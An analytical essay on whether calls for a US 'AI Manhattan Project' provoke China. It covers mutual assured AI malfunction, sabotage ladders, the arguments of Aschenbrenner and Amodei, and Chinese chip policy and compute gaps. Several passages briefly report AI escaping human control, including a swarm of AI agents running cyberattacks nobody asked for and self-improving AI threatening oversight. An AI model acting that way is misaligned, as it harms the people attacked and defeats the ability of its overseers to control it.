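It is harder to show that a crash program would usually fail through escalation, because that depends mainly on how likely China is to attack. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks the tree is too pessimistic about that likelihood. If China rarely attacked, more of the failures would come from losing the race or losing control.

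The tree also uses "escalation" for very different events, from a condemnation by Beijing to an attack on a data center. In the paper's example, the project gets ahead of China without producing anything decisive, and the balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing condemns the bid for monopoly as a severe escalation. This branch bears most directly on calls for a project, because the harm comes from what the Americans were trying to do rather than from anything they built.

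### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The authors conclude that no state can count on finishing a bid for AI dominance. They expect a standoff in which each power holds back because its rivals would disable its project, and they call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. The threat of sabotage alone might be enough to deter them, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains.

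Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is the default because attacking a large AI project is much easier than protecting one. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center against the fastest missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be hard to expand, and disloyal staff and hackers could still compromise it. A rival could strike during construction, or threaten something unrelated to AI.

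A project also has to be tolerable to every capable rival, since any one of them could disable it. If three rivals each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the project would have about a 49% chance of being disabled. The threat of sabotage doesn't require a treaty, only that states recognize the situation they are in. The authors expect the result to be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

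Their ladder of possible attacks starts with espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and how close it is. Covert sabotage comes next, and spoils the work without revealing who did it, or even that anyone did. Open cyberattacks follow, then physical attacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. The authors consider physical attacks probably unnecessary, and prefer the quieter methods because they cause little diplomatic damage. But the victim of an attack that passes for an accident learns nothing about the attacker's resolve, so deterrence would have to come from threats that the other side already knew about and believed.

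Whether the standoff exists yet is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between AI powers. But later that month Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be in the future, and that he didn't think China was paying attention to the idea. He expected this to change once more leaders joined what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", people who think very powerful AI could arrive within the decade.

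The two statements are compatible if the abstract is about vulnerability and Hendrycks was talking about what governments believe. Data centers were already easy to attack in March 2025, but the threat of an attack doesn't deter anyone if nobody has thought of it. An official American recommendation to race to AGI might help persuade Chinese leaders that superintelligence is a serious prospect, and so lead them to consider sabotage sooner, a possibility the authors don't discuss.

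### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM will need deliberate measures to keep it stable. They want the powers to make their escalation ladders clear to each other, so that a government hit by a limited cyberattack does not mistake it for the start of a war. They recommend building large data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want formal understandings not to fortify AI sites, modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defenses. A state that can protect its project no longer has to fear sabotage, and rumors of such protection might tempt rivals to strike while they still can.

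States would also need a way to tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots, and they would rely on espionage and inspections to do so. The authors suggest that AI systems could one day inspect code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits, which would protect its secrets. They also mention a joint off-switch. None of this would work on a leader who did not mind destruction, so the authors want to keep large stocks of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments.

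The desert compound the paper criticizes would meet several of these conditions, since it would be remote, visible from space and open to attack. A government that buried its project under a mountain would alarm its rivals more, because they would have to act before the work was finished or not at all. The paper's objection to the compound's visibility is therefore an argument that the project would fail. The project is provocative because of its goal, and the same compound with inspectors inside and no plan for a monopoly might be fairly close to what the paper recommends.

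Hendrycks and his co-authors do not intend the standoff to last for decades. States that want the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, since a project that rivals can check is less likely to be attacked. In the meantime, Hendrycks expects companies to keep developing AI as fast as they can while governments compete in areas such as robots, chips and drones.

### What a state program adds

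The authors also write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence are already underway, funded by some of the world's most powerful corporations. This complicates their case against the commission, because a superintelligence would be just as dangerous to China if a company built it. By their reasoning, Beijing should be preparing to disable the companies' projects, and an American state program would add little to the danger. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, citing the writer Robert Wright, commented that a rational adversary ought to have started already.

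Timing is part of the answer. The authors expect sabotage when a project nears an intelligence recursion that could suddenly change the balance of power, and today's commercial work may not yet look that close. But if the trigger is nearness to superintelligence, a company could reach that point before any state program did.

A state program would also make the purpose of the work much clearer. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post announcing the paper, Hendrycks predicts that rivals will respond if someone is "transparently aiming for a decisive strategic advantage". AI companies can say they want customers, which is true even if they also want superintelligence. A defense department with first claim on the country's chips would find it harder to give an innocent explanation. A state program might also move faster, though the authors doubt this, because clearances and secrecy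 would drive away researchers and slow down those who stayed.

Whether a project is secret could matter more to the risk of sabotage than who owns it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might secure such a project, describes the leading American labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. If so, a state program that shut the spies out would give Beijing more reason to use force, as Katzke and Futerman argue. Hendrycks told Frazier that trying to secure the labs against a superpower would take many years, damage American competitiveness and make the situation less stable.

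Chinese officials may already find it hard to tell the two kinds of project apart. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, discussed the paper alongside Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that President Trump had presented that January, although companies were to supply the money. An official who assumes that the US government can take over the companies' work whenever it wants would learn little from a commission's call for a government program.

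Some of the proposed remedies would require a larger government role. A company cannot negotiate an escalation ladder with China, and it has little reason to admit Chinese inspectors or put its data centers far from its customers. Washington would need substantial authority over American AI projects to make and keep these commitments. The argument therefore counts against a state-led race for dominance, but not against state control itself. A government program that could show rivals it was staying within limits might be less likely to provoke sabotage than several companies racing each other to recursive self-improvement.

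### Whether the threat is itself a provocation

"Superintelligence Strategy" says that for MAIM to work, each side's readiness to disable the other's AI projects "must be common knowledge". It also urges states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects, so that they are less tempted to use missiles. If a commission's call to race China to AGI might alarm Chinese leaders, so might a call from three prominent Americans for the United States to be able to disable China's AI projects and to make sure China knows it.

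The authors were also writing for policymakers. Hendrycks told Frazier that he had discussed the strategy with officials in Washington the week before. A representative of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, said that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

Hendrycks replies that states will have incentives to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone writes about it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), he and Adam Khoja present the stabilizing measures as a way to deal with those incentives. He also compares MAIM with an existing restraint. He told Frazier that China could take down an American power grid but doesn't, because the United States would probably do the same in return. On this view, stating the threat openly is safer, because a country that does not know the limits may cross one by accident.

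This threat differs from a declared race for dominance because China could avoid sabotage by not attempting a recursion, but could not avoid an American monopoly by holding back. The threat therefore corners Beijing less, provided that both sides know what would trigger it. The paper leaves the trigger rather open. It says a state can expect to lose its project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", which leaves the decision to whichever rival is most nervous.

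Their wording has also varied. In the summary Hendrycks posted with his announcement, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the expert version of the paper, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". A Chinese company that makes an ordinary commercial model is a competitor, so the posted summary could seem to put almost the whole Chinese industry at risk. The expert version covers only destabilizing projects and refers to threats of sabotage rather than sabotage itself. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, nevertheless reads the paper as a forecast of actual attacks.

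One reader of Hendrycks's post complained that the paper presented what its authors wanted as inevitable, as if trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a similar charge against people who say that China is already racing. If talk of a race can make one more likely, talk of sabotage can make sabotage more likely too. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that their strategy would do less harm than the commission's if states came to believe in it. That may be true, but the capabilities they recommend would look much the same to Beijing whether Washington meant to deter a reckless project or to cripple a competitor. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

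## The case that the race exists regardless

People who fear a matching program or sabotage assume that Chinese leaders learn something from what Americans say. Advocates of a crash program reply that China is racing already, or soon will be, so the United States has to win. Others don't want a crash program but think calls for one change almost nothing, because money, chips and rivalry drive the race.

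### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner begins by claiming that superintelligence would decide wars. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compares it to the technology that won the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage as the coalition had. He thinks this advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

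The comparison leaves out the step of turning a lead in AI research into weapons. The coalition already had its better weapons in the field, after decades of buying them and training with them. Aschenbrenner's argument relies on robot factories to make the new weapons quickly, though he suggests that superhuman hacking might be enough before those weapons are ready. If production took years, China would have time to respond.

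He then argues that China will compete once its leaders understand what is at stake. In June 2024 he rated Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American labs, but he thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Huawei's AI chips cost only about two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. In a decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. America's remaining advantage was in algorithms, which he thought Chinese spies could easily take.

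Aschenbrenner expects progress in AI to "wake up" the Chinese Communist Party. He lists yearly leaps in capability, the automation of software engineering, companies worth $10 trillion and trillion-dollar data centers. If he is right, this would happen without any American official calling for a Manhattan Project. But by his account the party had not yet woken up in mid-2024, and a loud official call could do the most to change a government's mind at that stage.

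Aschenbrenner argues for state control in *IV. The Project*. He thinks a company probably can't protect superintelligence from determined Chinese espionage. Doing so would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, secure workplaces and physical protection for the data centers, with help from the intelligence agencies. He also objects to a chief executive commanding what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he doubts that competing companies would slow down together when safety required it. He would accept an arrangement short of nationalization, in which the government deals with AI labs as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This is fairly close to the contracting program the commission proposed that November.

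A wide lead would then leave time for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader might have to pause for six months while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, which a country could do with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. He considers a safety treaty "fanciful", because if a few months' lead is decisive, either side could gain enormously by cheating. In the 1980s, by contrast, arms control left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating.

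Instead, he would wait until the United States was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He hopes this would prevent a last-ditch Chinese attack, though he also writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". For the deal to work, the Chinese government, having just learned it was losing, would have to trust a promise that the United States would soon be strong enough to break.

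Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of superintelligence whether or not anyone calls for a Manhattan Project. If he is right, such calls can only make this happen sooner, which he thinks would be better.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum post, disputes the forecast by asking which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. The writer doubts that it could be scaffolding, the software that helps a model do longer tasks, because a few engineers at the AI startup where the writer works built a good version in a few months. Advanced chips are a better candidate, but the United States already restricts their export without a crash program.

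### How two commissioners defended the recommendation

Jacob Helberg was both a commissioner and a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. On the day the report came out, he told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power" (Martina and Tong, 2024). He also said that China was already racing to AGI, a claim Lovely challenged.

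Helberg's historical argument would support an American program even if China were doing nothing. His claim about China is more relevant to the charge of provocation because it makes the program look like self-defense. That claim also conflicts with Aschenbrenner, who had said five months earlier that China had not yet recognized the importance of AGI.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Phib shared Lovely's doubts about Helberg's claim but still thought that, risks aside, the government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognized that AGI was possible. An anonymous comment is weak evidence about China, but it shows that someone can want a US program without believing that China has one.

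Michael Kuiken put more emphasis on the consequences of coming second. At a hearing on the report, he said that if China got to AGI first, the United States would be "at a perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). A Chinese official who believed him would have the same reason to race. His remark would have given Beijing a new argument for its own program only if it had not already reached that conclusion.

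### Keeping a lead without a crash program

Dario Amodei accepts much of the argument for a lead but doesn't ask for a state project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he proposed that companies slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

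His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

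Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's rule that a slowdown must be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If they slow down more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily. To keep the lead, he would refuse to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, improve security at AI companies, and crack down on unauthorized distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

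Amodei's rule leaves little room for the extra year or two he wants for safety work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, estimated the American lead at several months or more and expressed hope that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the lead were eight months, the rule would not allow even one extra year unless tighter controls widened the lead first. If American companies used up their whole lead, they would end up level with China, in the sort of race that Anthropic expects to push companies into releasing models without enough safety work.

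Amodei (2026) held the same position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and again supported both coordination with China and export controls.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks what Amodei means by a lead. One country might have the best models while the other has more robots, factories and everyday uses of AI. Anthropic had partly conceded this in May, when it said that China might make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more widely. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it gives one side something the other can't counter, such as cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems can't detect. Amodei's rule is therefore hard to apply,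 because companies can't slow down by exactly the size of a lead that nobody knows how to measure.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This seems a little unfair, since Amodei mentions the danger of losing control first and military domination second in the passage on China.

His better objection is that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to AGI. This objection applies to Aschenbrenner's two-year lead as well as Amodei's. A longer lead gives Americans more time to be careful, but it may also give Chinese leaders more reason to act before it grows. Aschenbrenner's answer is the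 late deal, and Amodei's is to seek coordination while keeping the chip controls. Both plans would require China to cooperate with a country that was deliberately holding it back.

### What drives the race without any call

American companies would have strong reasons to compete with each other even if China had no AI industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a few of these companies as being in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Jordan Schneider made a similar point when he told Kuiken that private capital had done the work of an AGI project. But Karpf does not conclude that governments are powerless to slow the race. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation can change what companies find profitable.

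China also learns what American companies can do from the models they release. In April 2026 Anthropic released to selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. This is only one analyst, quoted by a company that wants tighter chip controls, but the analyst was plainly reacting to the model and not to a congressional recommendation.

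According to Anthropic, Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. This motive does not require a belief in superintelligence. The LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* suggests that people who expect only gradual economic and military gains from AI may have even more reason to race. It attributes this outlook to many people in government and finance.

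American chip controls give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips, although Anthropic points out that China started its main chip fund and its Made in China 2025 plan years earlier. Beijing also wants China to lead in AI for its own sake.

Public calls may tell Beijing even less if its spies have already heard the same ideas in private. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner wrote about it. The report also says that Chinese intelligence has penetrated the leading labs. If so, Beijing could have heard about the idea well before the commission took it up.

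Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, comes close to saying that the calls don't matter. Two days after the commission's report, Transformer reported that he thought its Manhattan Project idea felt like a throwaway line meant to get attention. The LessWrong post mentions people who think "the cat is mostly out of the bag" and therefore favor both coordination to slow AI down and efforts by each country to adapt. Neither Ball nor the post says that Chinese policy would be the same without the calls. Ball was judging how serious the proposal was, and a reader in Beijing might have judged it differently.

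### If nobody had called for it

Even if Aschenbrenner had never published his essays, the commission had made only its other 31 recommendations, and no cabinet secretary had mentioned the Manhattan Project, American companies would still have raised enormous sums and released powerful models. Washington would still have restricted chips, and China's army would still have wanted AI. In its strongest form, the claim is that Chinese spending and policy would be about the same today without any of the calls made since 2024.

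*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) discusses Beijing's rejection of the slowdown that Amodei and others proposed. Singer thinks Beijing may well change its position as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, China's experience with its own AI could matter more than anything Americans recommend, which gives some support to the view that the race exists regardless of calls for a Manhattan Project.

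China's response to Amodei is mixed evidence for the claim. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called even a proposal to slow down an American containment strategy. If Beijing sees a bid for dominance whether Americans call for racing or for slowing down, ending the calls to race might not change its opinion. But Amodei's essay also asked for tighter chip controls, so the slowdown proposal may not have been the only cause of the reaction. China's commerce ministry also answered the essay, as Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. That a ministry responded to a chief executive's personal essay suggests that Beijing pays attention to such calls.

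The claim that the race would exist regardless also depends on what we imagine removing. If only the calls for a crash program disappear, the chip controls remain, and Chinese policy would plausibly look much the same. But people have defended those controls with the same talk of a race that advocates use for a crash program. Without that talk, Washington might have adopted weaker controls, and China might have felt less need to make its own chips. The claim is therefore much less plausible as a defense of race talk in general than as a defense of the commission's recommendation.

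Critics can also accept that a race exists and still argue that calls for a Manhattan Project make it faster, more secret or more hostile. Even if China's total spending stayed the same, Beijing could move a tenth of it from companies that publish their research to military laboratories that don't. Americans would then know less about Chinese AI and have more reason to assume the worst. The program's name could also add to the hostility. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* cites an observer's remark that the commission hadn't chosen the name "Apollo Project", which would have referred to a race that ended in a moon landing.

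Even a small effect on the speed of China's progress would matter by the advocates' own standards. If a Chinese program would otherwise take five years, making it 5% faster would save almost three months. That would erase a two-month American lead, which Aschenbrenner already considers too short to leave any time for safety. Yet a 5% change would be very hard to detect in Chinese budgets, so Chinese policy could look "about the same" despite a change that mattered. The same difficulty prevents critics from proving that the calls had any effect.

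### What the advocates still have to show

Advocates need to show that joining the race openly would leave the United States safer than competing as it does now. Suppose the country is eight months ahead and a declared crash program would add six months to its lead. If China responded by making up four months, the lead would grow to ten, but if China made up eight, the lead would shrink to six and relations would probably be worse as well.

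Aschenbrenner avoids this calculation by assuming "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort" whatever Washington does. China would then already be doing all it could, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would keep the whole six months. But this assumption is hard to reconcile with his description of a Chinese leadership that had not yet recognized the importance of AGI. If American data centers and valuations can alert that leadership, an American crash program presumably can too, and perhaps sooner.

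The program would also have to add something that narrower measures could not. Aschenbrenner has a good point that companies will struggle to protect their work from a foreign state. But the government could help them with vetting, guards and counterintelligence without announcing a race to AGI. Shutting out Chinese spies might still alarm Beijing, but it would not commit Washington to winning the race.

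Openness is easier to defend. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for the project and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. Nobody could keep a program of that size secret for long, and a secret one would escape most democratic control. But Congress could debate the funding in public without making victory over China the project's purpose.

Finally, a lead makes the country safer only if officials are willing to give some of it up. Aschenbrenner says he isn't confident that a government project would make such choices competently. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay after ambiguous safety results, when they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Officials who had won their funding by promising to beat China would find it especially hard to order the delay.

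## Whether China was already racing to AGI

Aschenbrenner assumes that China will make an all-out effort whatever Washington does, and Helberg said in November 2024 that the effort had already begun. Such an effort should be visible in plans, budgets, factories and chip orders. Anything China did before 19 November 2024 cannot have been a response to the commission's recommendation. Later steps have several possible causes, so judging whether they were a response requires looking at their content as well as their dates.

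Several Chinese companies have said openly for years that they want to build AGI. It is much less clear whether the Chinese state wants AGI, and a crash program by definition requires state involvement.

### Chinese policy before the commission's report

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan with the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, writes that this goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. The goal doesn't depend on AGI, though an American listener could easily take it for an AGI deadline. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) describes the plan as a way to get AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, later published the testimony as *Competing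 AI strategies for the US and China*.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo, a group of two dozen senior party officials, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 and to the risks. This is the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include any chatbot that can both write poems and fix code. The Politburo set no deadline and announced no budget. Party leaders were therefore interested in some kind of general AI more than a year and a half before the commission's report, though perhaps not the kind the commission meant.

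Chinese leaders committed much more firmly to chips. Chan dates their plan to lead the world in every major part of the semiconductor industry to 2014, when the government also set up a national chip fund. The fund's third round, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), followed in May 2024.

Chan argues that two sets of American decisions made this old ambition urgent. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it.

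The controls also changed how Chinese officials talked about AI. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance*, from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, official documents used to call for international cooperation on AI. After Washington set out to constrain China's progress, many in China wanted an AI industry that sanctions couldn't hurt.

Some Chinese companies were pursuing AGI without prompting from Beijing or Washington. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek in 2023 with AGI as its declared goal. In a July 2024 interview, he said the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026) treats Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in a country where people discuss AGI less than Americans do.

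If Helberg meant companies like DeepSeek, he was right that someone in China was racing to AGI, but he had less support for a claim about the country as a whole. In the same report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote that Xi Jinping had recognized the potential advantages of seizing the "high ground" in innovation. Most heads of government would probably agree with Xi, so this does little to show that China as a country was racing to AGI.

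### A Manhattan Project for chips

China does have a documented crash program, but its purpose is to make chips. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML sells them, and it needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. The Shenzhen team included former ASML engineers. As of December 2025, its machine could produce the light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

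Those people, not Chinese officials, compared it to the Manhattan Project, and the comparison fits better than most. The Chinese project was secret, and one recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country, and kept its own teams apart so that few people knew the scope of the work. State media has named Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of Xi, as the head of the wider semiconductor strategy.

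Reuters described the prototype as the result of a six-year government initiative. China began aggressively recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019. The United States had started pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China a year earlier, and it put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. The Chinese effort was therefore about five years old when the commission published its report. One person familiar with the project said its aim was to make advanced chips on entirely Chinese machines, because China wanted the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains".

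China would want to make its own advanced chips even if it had no interest in AGI, because they go into phones, cars and missiles as well as AI data centers. An advocate of an American crash program might still call the chip effort the first stage of a Chinese AGI program, as the uranium plants were for the bomb. That comparison is weak because enriched uranium on that scale had only one use in 1945.

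The program gives critics of the calls some support, because it shows that American policy can push China into a secret, state-led technical effort, much as the security dilemma would predict. However, Washington pushed China by blocking purchases that Chinese companies wanted to make, which an advisory commission's recommendation does not do.

### Policy and money after the report

The first major change of tone after November 2024 came in April 2025, when Xi held a Politburo study session on AI and, according to MERICS, urged a nationwide mobilization for an "independent and controllable" system of hardware and software. To be fully self-sufficient, China would have to make its own models, the chips that train and run them, and the software frameworks developers use to build them.

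In August 2025 the State Council set out detailed goals for "AI Plus", its initiative to spread AI through the economy. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. This slightly overstates the target, which concerns how widely people use smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. Premier Li Qiang had announced the initiative in March 2024, eight months before the commission's report, so the report could have influenced at most the details.

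The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI, five times as many as in the previous plan, and computing power has its own chapter. The increase is not strong evidence of a race to AGI, because the previous plan came out in March 2021, before ChatGPT, and almost any government would write more about AI now. Any wording on general AI in a Chinese plan is also as ambiguous as the Politburo's 2023 phrase, so specific commitments are better evidence. Those that Chan and VandeHei describe concern computing power, chips, robots and the use of AI in industry. The plan does have language that sounds like a crash program, but it is about chips. Chan quotes a call for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, with a particular focus on semiconductors.

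Chinese governments also spend heavily to help AI companies. According to American Affairs, this support includes data centers, vouchers for computing time, industry funds and rules that require public bodies to buy certain products. Robots and other physical uses of AI are a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, according to Chan.

Not all of this money has gone where AI developers need it. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) reports that China built data centers too fast, left many of them underused and canceled some projects. Beijing has since tightened approvals and explored a state-run national cloud that would pool the country's computing capacity. Officials could use such a cloud to direct chips to a single crash program, but Rosa & Roubini describe it as a remedy for waste. The underused data centers are also evidence against an all-out race, although some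 may hold chips poorly suited to training large models.

### Companies that want AGI

The closest thing to an announced AGI program in China is the Touch High plan of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), a Beijing company. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reported in July that founder Tang Jie had described the plan in a letter to employees. According to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), Zhipu will concentrate for two years on AI that can work alone for hours or weeks, groups of agents that cooperate like a company's staff, models that train themselves entirely, and safety. Two days before the letter, Zhipu sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), which it plans to spend by the end of 2027.

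Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Tang has since called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight. Other Chinese developers are working on it too. In June, Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, described them as trying to close a gap with the United States. Anthropic was reporting at the time that its Mythos model had moved closer to such self-improvement. The Chinese developers' work looks like a response to what American companies had built.

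It is harder to establish how far these companies think AI will go. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu does not fit this view well, because he told an Alibaba conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. But if the impression is broadly right, the fear behind a matching program is weaker, because second place is easier to accept in a race to AGI than in a race to superintelligence.

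Chinese officials may be changing their minds about very powerful AI. As recently as September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that they largely saw AI as powerful but governable. Two months later, an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that some readers take this as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown. The essay is evidence that people near the leadership now take very powerful AI seriously, but they could do so without wanting to build it first.

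### The size of the gap

In April 2026, Chan estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by "several months or more". In September, VandeHei reported that most experts Axios had consulted put the lag at about half a year. VandeHei added that there is no fully reliable way to measure it and that every new model changes the estimates.

In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China argue that this figure should not reassure Americans. They say that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their example is a Zhipu model from September 2026. According to an American AI developer, it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But this example still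 shows a lag of five months, which is close to the usual estimate. The committees make a stronger point about safety. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, so a five-month lag gives defenders very little time.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the AI computing capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese firms. It expects the American total to be six or seven times as large in 2027. After that, much depends on whether Washington enforces its controls and whether China can produce more chips:

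| American policy | US capacity as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strictly enforces controls on chips, smuggling and rentals | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium considers a policy between the two most likely. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved toward the stricter policy with a rule against Chinese developers renting American computing power in overseas data centers.

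China depends on imported and rented chips because it makes few good ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. In a text for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

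Because China produces so few AI chips, an American export license can matter more than a Chinese mobilization. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Spending is just as lopsided. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. China's $138 billion venture fund, much of which is for other technologies, equals about eleven weeks of that spending.

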